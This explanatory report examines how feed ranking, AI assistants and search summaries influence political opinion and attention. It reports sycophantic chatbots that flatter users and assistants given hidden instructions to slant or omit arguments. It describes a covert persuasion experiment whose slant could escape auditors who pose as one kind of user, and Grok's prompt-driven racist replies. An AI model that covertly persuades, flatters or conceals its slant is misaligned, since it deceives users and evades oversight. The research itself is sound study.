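People look at the top of a list far more than the bottom. As a simple model, suppose that a list has ten places and that attention falls as 1/rank, so the second item gets half as much as the first and the tenth gets a tenth as much. The share of attention that goes to the item at rank r is then:

share = (1/r) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) = (1/r) ÷ 2.93

| Rank | Share of attention |
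|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 3% |

Moving an item from tenth place to first raises its share of attention from about 3 per cent to 34 per cent. The other nine items each drop one place, even if the operator never changes their scores, and the former leader loses half its audience. Real attention may fall with rank faster or more slowly than this, and the pattern will differ between someone who scrolls through hundreds of posts and someone who reads only the first few.

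The order of search results can also influence people's behaviour and political beliefs. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites 2015 work on this by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, as well as studies of Google and YouTube that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which personalisation cuts people off from opposing views. These findings are compatible, because a search engine could influence people by showing everyone the same slanted list.

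### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether a real platform's ranking changes political opinions. In July 2023 they recruited active US users of X through the polling firm YouGov. About 76 per cent were using X's default, the algorithmic For You feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study.

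In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Some had switched the algorithm on, some had switched it off, and the rest, who had kept their original feed, served as comparison groups. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
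| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and made their opinions more conservative. It had no detectable effect on which party they identified with, how they felt about the other party, or their wellbeing. Switching it off had no statistically significant effect on any outcome in the table.

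An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile for conservative attitudes. On individual questions, people who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

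The main weakness is that the political effects rest on the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample. The 95 per cent range for the combined effect runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' opinions hardly changed, but the sample is too small to be sure. Switching off had no effect in a comparison of 3,759 people, so a small sample does not explain that result.

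The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3 per cent. Posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common, and posts by news organisations 58 per cent less common.

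### Why switching off did not reverse the shift

The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists (an effect of 0.18 standard deviations) but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts.

Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts, and the algorithm keeps showing her activists until she follows ten of them. She will still see those ten if she returns to the chronological feed, which shows only accounts she follows. Gauthier and colleagues tested this idea by looking at what participants would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the study. People who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have seen 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched it on.

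Another possible explanation is that people who had picked the chronological feed themselves differed from everyone else in ways that made them react more strongly. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits and found the same pattern, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

If the first explanation is correct, a right to turn off personalised ranking, such as the EU's right to a feed without profiling, protects new users better than it protects people who have already used a personalised feed for years.

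### The Meta experiments of 2020

Earlier evidence suggested that ranking had no effect on people's politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. In the best-known experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and their hostility toward the other party did not detectably change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three related experiments that removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political ads. None of these changed political attitudes either.

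The experiments on X and Meta agree on the tests they share. Switching to a chronological feed did not change political attitudes or reduce hostility between the parties on any of the platforms. Meta's users had already spent years with the algorithm, so they may have kept following the accounts it had led them to. The experiments seem to conflict because the new result on X comes from switching the algorithm on, which the Meta experiments did not test.

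Experiments that paid people to leave Facebook altogether fit this explanation, because people who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving before the 2020 election seemed to lower support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance.

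But X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020 in its users, content and ownership, and its algorithm may have had a stronger political effect. A study that switched the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it would help settle the question, but such people are hard to find.

### Changing the ranking on purpose

In reranking experiments, researchers move particular kinds of posts up or down and leave the rest of the feed alone, whereas switching between feeds changes many things at once. They can do this without the platform's help by using a browser extension that rearranges posts before they appear on the screen.

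In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tried this on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. They published the results in *Science* in 2025. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of a typical participant's feed.

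For a week, the extension pushed these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while comparison groups saw their normal feeds. Participants then rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made participants 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. About 74 per cent of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

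Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the normal feeds with five alternatives, including ranking constructive posts higher, replacing political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and adding news from a range of reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees.

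That is a very small effect, and the study had ten main outcomes, so one could have looked significant by chance. Still, all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, and the result resembles what Piccardi and colleagues found. The experiment may also have understated the effect, because it did not change people's phone apps, where most people use social media. The rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other party, or knowledge of the news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

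These experiments found changes in hostility, but the study that switched people to X's own algorithm did not. One likely reason is that the reranking experiments targeted hostile posts, whereas X's algorithm also brought in more entertainment and removed much of the news. The X study could also have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

The researchers used reranking mainly to reduce hostility, but it can also increase hostility. An operator could apply reranking to every user at once, without asking for consent or installing anything on their devices.

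### Intended tilt and engagement tilt

A feed can favour one side because the operator wants it to, or because that side's posts attract more replies and shares and the operator has set the system to maximise those. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), prefers the second explanation for X. He sees the change in users' attitudes as a possible by-product of competition for attention.

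Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study by Huszár and colleagues, which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Musk's politics therefore cannot be the only cause of the rightward tilt, though he could have added to it.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found a similar tilt when it compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one, before the platform was renamed X. The engagement-based feed gave right-leaning accounts more exposure and left-leaning accounts less, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. It also tended to give provocative accounts more exposure and news organisations less, much as Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

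Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, but the posts the algorithm was most likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. Replies may be part of the cause. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports that replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions but seemed to have an outsized effect. When people argued with a post they disliked, the system counted the reply as interest and showed them more posts like it.

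This happened more to Democrats. Ziv Epstein, who co-wrote the study, told Gault that X might contain more right-wing content or that Democrats might be more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. The study was observational, so it cannot show which explanation is right. But it shows how a feed could fill with one side's posts because the other side keeps objecting to them.

Engagement does not always fully explain a feed's political tilt. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) examined what German users would see if they followed leading politicians from every party in parliament. Among the 100 users who appeared most often in the For You feed, 48 per cent of appearances came from members or supporters of the far-right party AfD, or from supporters of far-right ideology or conspiracy theories. Engagement and unknown factors related to party each accounted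 for some of the over-representation of the political extremes.

If a party's posts appear in a feed more often than engagement alone would predict, the gap is worth investigating, but it does not prove intent. Suppose one party's posts make up 60 per cent of the political posts in a feed, and a model that uses only engagement predicts 52 per cent. The other 8 percentage points might come from a secret boost, or from a spam filter that wrongly removes more of the other party's posts. The comparison can also miss a real boost, because when an operator secretly promotes a post, more people see and like it, and its high position later seems to result from its popularity.

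If published code contained a rule that raised posts about a named candidate, that would be strong evidence of intent, but the absence of such a rule would be much weaker evidence of innocence. When X released code in January 2026, it left out the weights, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The August release included them, but Mick found in December that a switch controlling one new penalty was still missing from the public code. An operator could also tilt the ranking through the prediction model's training data, which the code would not reveal. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code and let outside reviewers check that it matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

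Someone with access to the running system could do a better test by feeding it pairs of posts that differed only in the author's party, with the same history of likes and replies, and comparing the scores. A consistent gap would mean that the system was responding to party or to something closely tied to it. Investigators could also look for sudden changes in reach. If a politician's reach doubled overnight while users reacted to the posts as before, the operator had probably changed something.

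Even then, only internal records such as messages and test results could show why the operator made the change. They might also show that the operator discovered an accidental tilt and decided to keep it. Commercial pressure would not fully excuse that decision. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by about 22 seconds and of Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased daily use of X by 19 seconds.

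## How an AI assistant's framing can shift opinions

A social media feed selects from posts that other people have written, but an AI assistant writes its own answers. Its operator can therefore influence how those answers frame a subject, through the facts they include, the words they use and what they emphasize. An answer about rent control, for example, could begin with tenants who kept their homes or with landlords who stopped building. Both versions might be accurate, but they would leave different impressions, and a user who sees only one cannot compare them.

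### Where an operator can tilt an answer

Training data is the earliest opportunity to shape an assistant's framing, because a model picks up the leanings of the text it learns from, whether or not anyone intended it to. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbots, reports that most of the larger models lean slightly to the left on average, though a single model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. A developer could create a lean deliberately by adding some newspapers to the data and removing others.

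Training feedback gives finer control, because whoever rates a model's answers decides what counts as a good one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 political conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, publicly downloadable model from about 6 percentage points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model.

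An operator can change how a chatbot frames an issue by editing its system prompt, without retraining the model. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss the defence budget with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but hidden instructions made one frame them in favour of cuts and another in favour of increases. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the other two shifted their preferences in the direction of the framing. Some people instead held firmly to their original views, including a third of the conservatives who used the chatbot that favoured cuts. The study was small and exploratory, and it excluded 178 of the 514 recruits because they did not finish.

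When an assistant searches the web, the operator can also influence which sources it chooses. In a pilot study reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) secretly instructed an assistant to search for evidence that social media benefits mental health, to cite that evidence and not to look for the other side. Every citation could be genuine, but even arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as the researcher David Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

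A chatbot can withhold information by refusing to answer a question. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which Google's chatbot Bard declined to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. Suggested questions, by contrast, prompt users to raise subjects they might not have thought of, so they can affect which answers people get even when no answer is slanted.

Some of the slant in a model's answers comes from how users word their questions. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for models anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent for closed commercial models. So two people may get opposite answers about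 immigration without the operator having done anything, and an investigator has to compare answers to identically worded questions before blaming anyone.

### Grok in 2025

The best-known case of a biased assistant is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked Grok about a player's statistics.

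xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said that the change had bypassed its usual review. It never named the person responsible. Grok told users that its instructions were to accept the claim as real, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a chatbot is not a reliable source about itself. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. After the May episode it began publishing Grok's prompts.

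In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. There are three explanations:

- Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to an instruction that xAI had added over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. She thinks that its training and the material it draws on probably contributed.
- xAI blamed a software update on the night of July 7 that brought back some old instructions. By removing lines and testing the results, it traced the behaviour to a few of them, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering.
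- Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), which reports that the update was live for 16 hours.

All three may be partly right. Outsiders can't tell, because only xAI could examine the system as it ran then. But it is fairly clear that a few sentences of instructions changed Grok's replies across X within hours, and that in the May episode somebody wrote them on purpose. Nobody measured whether the replies changed any opinions. Users noticed both episodes quickly because the replies were so blatant, and an operator trying to persuade people would presumably be more careful.

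### When a chatbot argues openly

The first experiments tested writing tools. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that kept suggesting text favoring one side, which shifted both their posts and their opinions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this happens because people who write with such a tool react to its suggestions instead of searching their memories for ideas. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a chatbot without knowing that it might have a partisan slant. Their opinions moved toward the slant even when it went against their own party.

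Since 2025, most experiments have used chatbots instructed to change people's minds. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes one by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that the shift was about ten points in Canada and Poland. It was more than ten points for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions about it.

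The much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. Agreement with the model's side rose by about 9 percentage points in a typical condition. In the follow-up test, which used GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message of 200 words.

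The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalised propaganda. But when researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

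Quantity also seems to explain why chatbots can beat skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than that. A typical AI reply had 294 words and began almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The debaters were still behind after eight hours of coaching, but the gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed.

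An operator may care more about what people do than what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation with a chatbot made people up to 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

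These effects are large for politics, where advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai. But the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation, and participants in the experiment by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe is not paid to talk to it and has no such warning.

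### When the assistant agrees with the user

In ordinary use, an assistant is more likely to agree with people than to argue with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to repair a conflict with someone.

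*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes sycophancy partly to training on human ratings. Developers can also make it worse by accident when they train models to sound friendly, as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found.

An AI assistant that favours each user's side can bring people with opposing views closer together rather than make their views more extreme. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investments, gifts to strangers and support for public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's side than against it. Among those who consulted it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard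 deviations closer together than their counterparts who had no AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent had expected the opposite.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people mostly discount the flattery and use the information. A more sycophantic version of the AI brought people together less, but it still did not drive them apart compared with no AI. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, reports less reassuring results from 3,285 people who discussed four contested political issues. Standard models had no effect on their attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, but deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did.

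Sycophancy is a poor tool for an operator with a political aim, because it supports each user's own view rather than the operator's. It could still help by keeping people using the assistant. In the 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to return to it. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that extra flattery made people slightly less keen to use the AI again. The two findings are compatible if people like the current amount of flattery and don't want more. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that flattery made unwelcome information easier to accept.

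### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues studied what happens when an operator quietly slants an assistant that people use for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice input and a phone version, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could import their preferences from the assistant they already used, and they spent four weeks getting used to the new one before the experiment began.

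On August 4, 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- 1,422 people got an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions.
- 1,106 people got the same assistant without those instructions.
- 632 people also got the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

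The policy was well suited to persuasion. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, it has had supporters in both parties, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. It is also a policy an AI company might promote, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it.

The hidden instructions allowed the assistant to bring up basic income at most once in a conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted. If another model flagged a mention at the end of a reply as forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

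Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. After five weeks, only a third of those with the slanted assistant had seen a mention of basic income. For all participants, the researchers then put an economics story in the daily news digest on September 9 and added suggested questions about economic topics on September 16. These changes nearly doubled that share, to 60 per cent. Without them, reaching that level would have taken about 11 more weeks. The other 40 per cent never saw a mention, and the assistant raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of all conversations.

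The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. Positive numbers mean that people moved toward the side the AI argued.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% range | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% range | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

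A shift of 0.034 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile, while a shift of 0.36 would move them to about the 64th. The covert effect passed the researchers' preregistered statistical test for movement in the intended direction only. However, its 95 per cent range just touches zero, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate. The researchers detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment, and the estimates did not grow from week to week.

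In a separate test, a single overt conversation with either of the assistant's underlying models shifted opinions on basic income by at least 0.56 standard deviations, so weak models don't explain the result.

Even with such mild instructions, people who used the slanted assistant rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages, so the commercial damage appeared in their stated views but not in how much they used the assistant.

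### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

The overt conversation had 0.36 ÷ 0.034, or about 10.6 times, the effect of the covert campaign. Rare exposure is one reason. If the 40 per cent who never saw a mention did not change their minds, the whole average came from the other 60 per cent:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06

Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation that counted only people with whom the assistant had argued the intended side. Among those who finished the study, the hidden instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. The calculation gives an estimated effect of 0.068, with a 95 per cent range from zero to 0.136. This estimate would be slightly too high if mentions that did not argue the intended side also had some effect.

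Either way, a large gap remains. The factor of 10.6 is roughly the product of two smaller factors: 1.7 because some people were never exposed, and 6.3 because the exposure itself was weak. Even if every participant had received the same kind of brief mention, the average shift would have been only about 0.06.

In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. Since chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, a passing remark should shift opinions much less than a sustained argument.

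Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, while a covert mention might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who'd had a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14, about twice the figure for everyone exposed. This comparison is only suggestive, because it depends on when people chose to talk about money or work. The overt effect might also have faded. If it had shrunk as in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.13 to 0.15 would have remained after a month, which would close much of the gap. Nobody knows how long either effect lasted, because Velez and colleagues dropped a planned four-week follow-up survey after finding such a small covert effect in the first one.

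More mentions did not seem to make participants more persuaded. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. The groups differed by only about one conversation, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of twenty.

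The pilot study on social media suggests that secrecy is not the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had secret instructions either to defend it or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the overt conversation on basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero, at 0.03, by the end of the main experiment. The pilot was not registered in advance and concerned a different issue, but it suggests that an operator may shift opinions more by waiting until people ask about a subject and then slanting the whole answer than by dropping hints.

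### From the experiment to a real operator

Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to work less well on more prominent or polarised issues, and the small effects in the contest between Harris and Trump support this. But a company seeking influence might care less about a presidential election than about a data centre permit, a ballot measure or an obscure regulation, where people have weak opinions and hear few rival arguments. Basic income may be a fair test of persuasion on such issues, rather than an unusually easy one.

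Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt, and their restrained prompt probably understates what a determined operator could do. They acknowledge that training a model to persuade, or drawing on biased sources, could have a larger effect, but argue that forceful persuasion is easier to detect and puts users off. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports this argument, since people who came to see a chatbot as biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. The argument is weaker when lock-in makes it hard for users to leave.

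How far a slanted assistant could shift opinions depends on how often people bring up politics themselves. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, concerned elections or voting, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. If that share held all year, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on these subjects. But political conversations are unlikely to be spread evenly across users, and the people who have the most of them tend to be the hardest to persuade.

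Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend with one assistant. The weekly surveys showed no build-up and the pilot effect faded, so multiplying 0.034 by six would not give the effect of a year. But the experiment can't rule out slow effects. Participants had used their assistant for only four weeks when the slant began, and they had been told they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary than users of a commercial product.

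An operator would have to hide the slant from outsiders as well as users. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion must appear in what the assistant writes, so auditors could send it the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes. In their experiment, however, the assistant argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. An auditor who posed as only one kind of person would have seen it argue only one side. If the auditor's wording varied, some of the differences in the answers would come from the model's tendency to echo users, which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found.

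### A small effect on a billion users

One percentage point of a billion people is 10 million. That number is a poor measure of power, because those people live in different countries and most of the decisions they vote on aren't close.

Close elections are the exception. If 40 per cent of voters use the same assistant and a covert campaign moves 1 per cent of those users from one candidate to the other, 0.4 per cent of voters switch and the margin changes by 0.8 percentage points. This calculation assumes the experiment's estimate of 1 point is correct, although its range includes zero, and applies it to a choice between candidates, where the effect would probably be smaller.

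Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect to that of campaign advertisements, which political scientists have long considered small. But rival campaigns buy advertisements against each other, and journalists can see them. If one company slanted the most popular assistant, its opponents might not know that they needed to respond.

In *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, an essay on chatbots and voting, Badouard (2026) recalls that sociologists since the 1950s have found the media's influence to be limited and mostly indirect. People tend to adopt the opinions of those around them, and many get their news from better-informed acquaintances. These social ties could dampen the effect of a slanted assistant, or spread it to people who never use one.

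The experiment on basic income may have missed one kind of influence because the assistant always argued against the participant's view. An operator with a single goal would also reach people who already agreed with it. Their opinions could hardly move, so a survey would show little effect, but they might become more likely to vote, donate or sign. In the petition experiment, people who already agreed accounted for most of the extra signatures.

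The questionnaires also covered only whether people supported basic income, not whether it had come to seem more important to them than crime or health care. An assistant that mentions a policy every few weeks might leave someone's opinion of it unchanged and still make them think of it first when they consider what the government should do.

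## Who decides which matters get attention

An issue can disappear from politics without anyone changing their mind about it, because people have too much else to read. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", in an essay on designing organisations for a world rich in information (Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* quotes his conclusion that people then need to allocate attention efficiently among the many sources that could consume it.

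People often rely on others to decide what gets their attention. A minister who receives 5,000 pages a day and can read 50 depends on a private office to pick the right 50. Rationing attention means deciding which matters get some of a limited supply of human attention and which get none. This influences what a government can decide, since ministers cannot act on reports they never see and voters cannot demand action on problems they have never heard of. Bachrach and Baratz would have recognised it as a source of nondecisions. Operators now use AI to select both what citizens read about public affairs and which of their letters and complaints reach officials.

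### When a summary replaces the source

Google's AI Overviews are probably the most widely seen example. When a search triggers one, a language model writes a short answer from web pages, and Google usually places it above the ordinary results, with links to the pages it used. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users. It also notes that overviews appear without users choosing to open them, unlike chatbots.

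*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized test of how AI overviews affect reading. For two weeks, 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer ran a browser extension. Some participants saw Google as usual. For others, the extension deleted each overview and moved the remaining results up. About 42 per cent of searches triggered an overview.

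On those searches, the overviews cut clicks on unpaid results by 39.8 per cent, from about six for every ten searches to fewer than four, according to the updated figures from Agarwal and Sen. Searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5 per cent. People did not search more often to compensate, and they clicked on advertisements as much as before. Links inside the overviews produced only about 8 per cent of all clicks. Participants who lost the overviews said they found information just as easily and rated the results about as highly.

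The effect on the whole web is smaller, because most searches don't trigger an overview. If the other searches lead to clicks at the same underlying rate, the total loss of unpaid clicks is:

0.42 × 0.398 ≈ 0.17, or 17 per cent

Individual sites may lose more or less than this. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Wikipedia loses about 5 per cent of its search referrals, though Google disputes the measure. Xu and colleagues cite an estimated loss of about 15 per cent of traffic to Wikipedia's English articles.

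Evidence from ordinary browsing agrees with the experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of users, who clicked on a result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. This gap alone does not show that overviews caused the difference, because Google may show them mainly for questions that people could answer at a glance anyway. The experiment makes that explanation much less likely.

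Fewer clicks mean less money for reporting. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21 per cent of its staff. Google introduced AI overviews only in 2024, so they cannot explain the whole fall. But these summaries depend on reporting, and if a local newspaper closes, search engines cannot summarise the council meetings the paper would have covered.

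Publishers have struggled to get out of this arrangement. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) recounts how the judge in a US monopoly case against Google declined in September 2025 to let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI products, because no publisher had testified. Authorities in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India are now examining Google's AI search. Agarwal and Sen doubt that a right to opt out would bring readers back, because an overview built from other sites would still appear above the publisher's link.

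AI answers can broaden what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment on the Washington Post's website in the autumn of 2024. Of 37,561 readers who used the search box, 10,922 saw an AI answer that cited up to five articles, and the rest saw ordinary results. The study concludes that AI search spread readers' collective attention more widely and increased the information they consumed in common. However, Google has less reason to send readers to other publishers' articles than the Post had to send them to its own.

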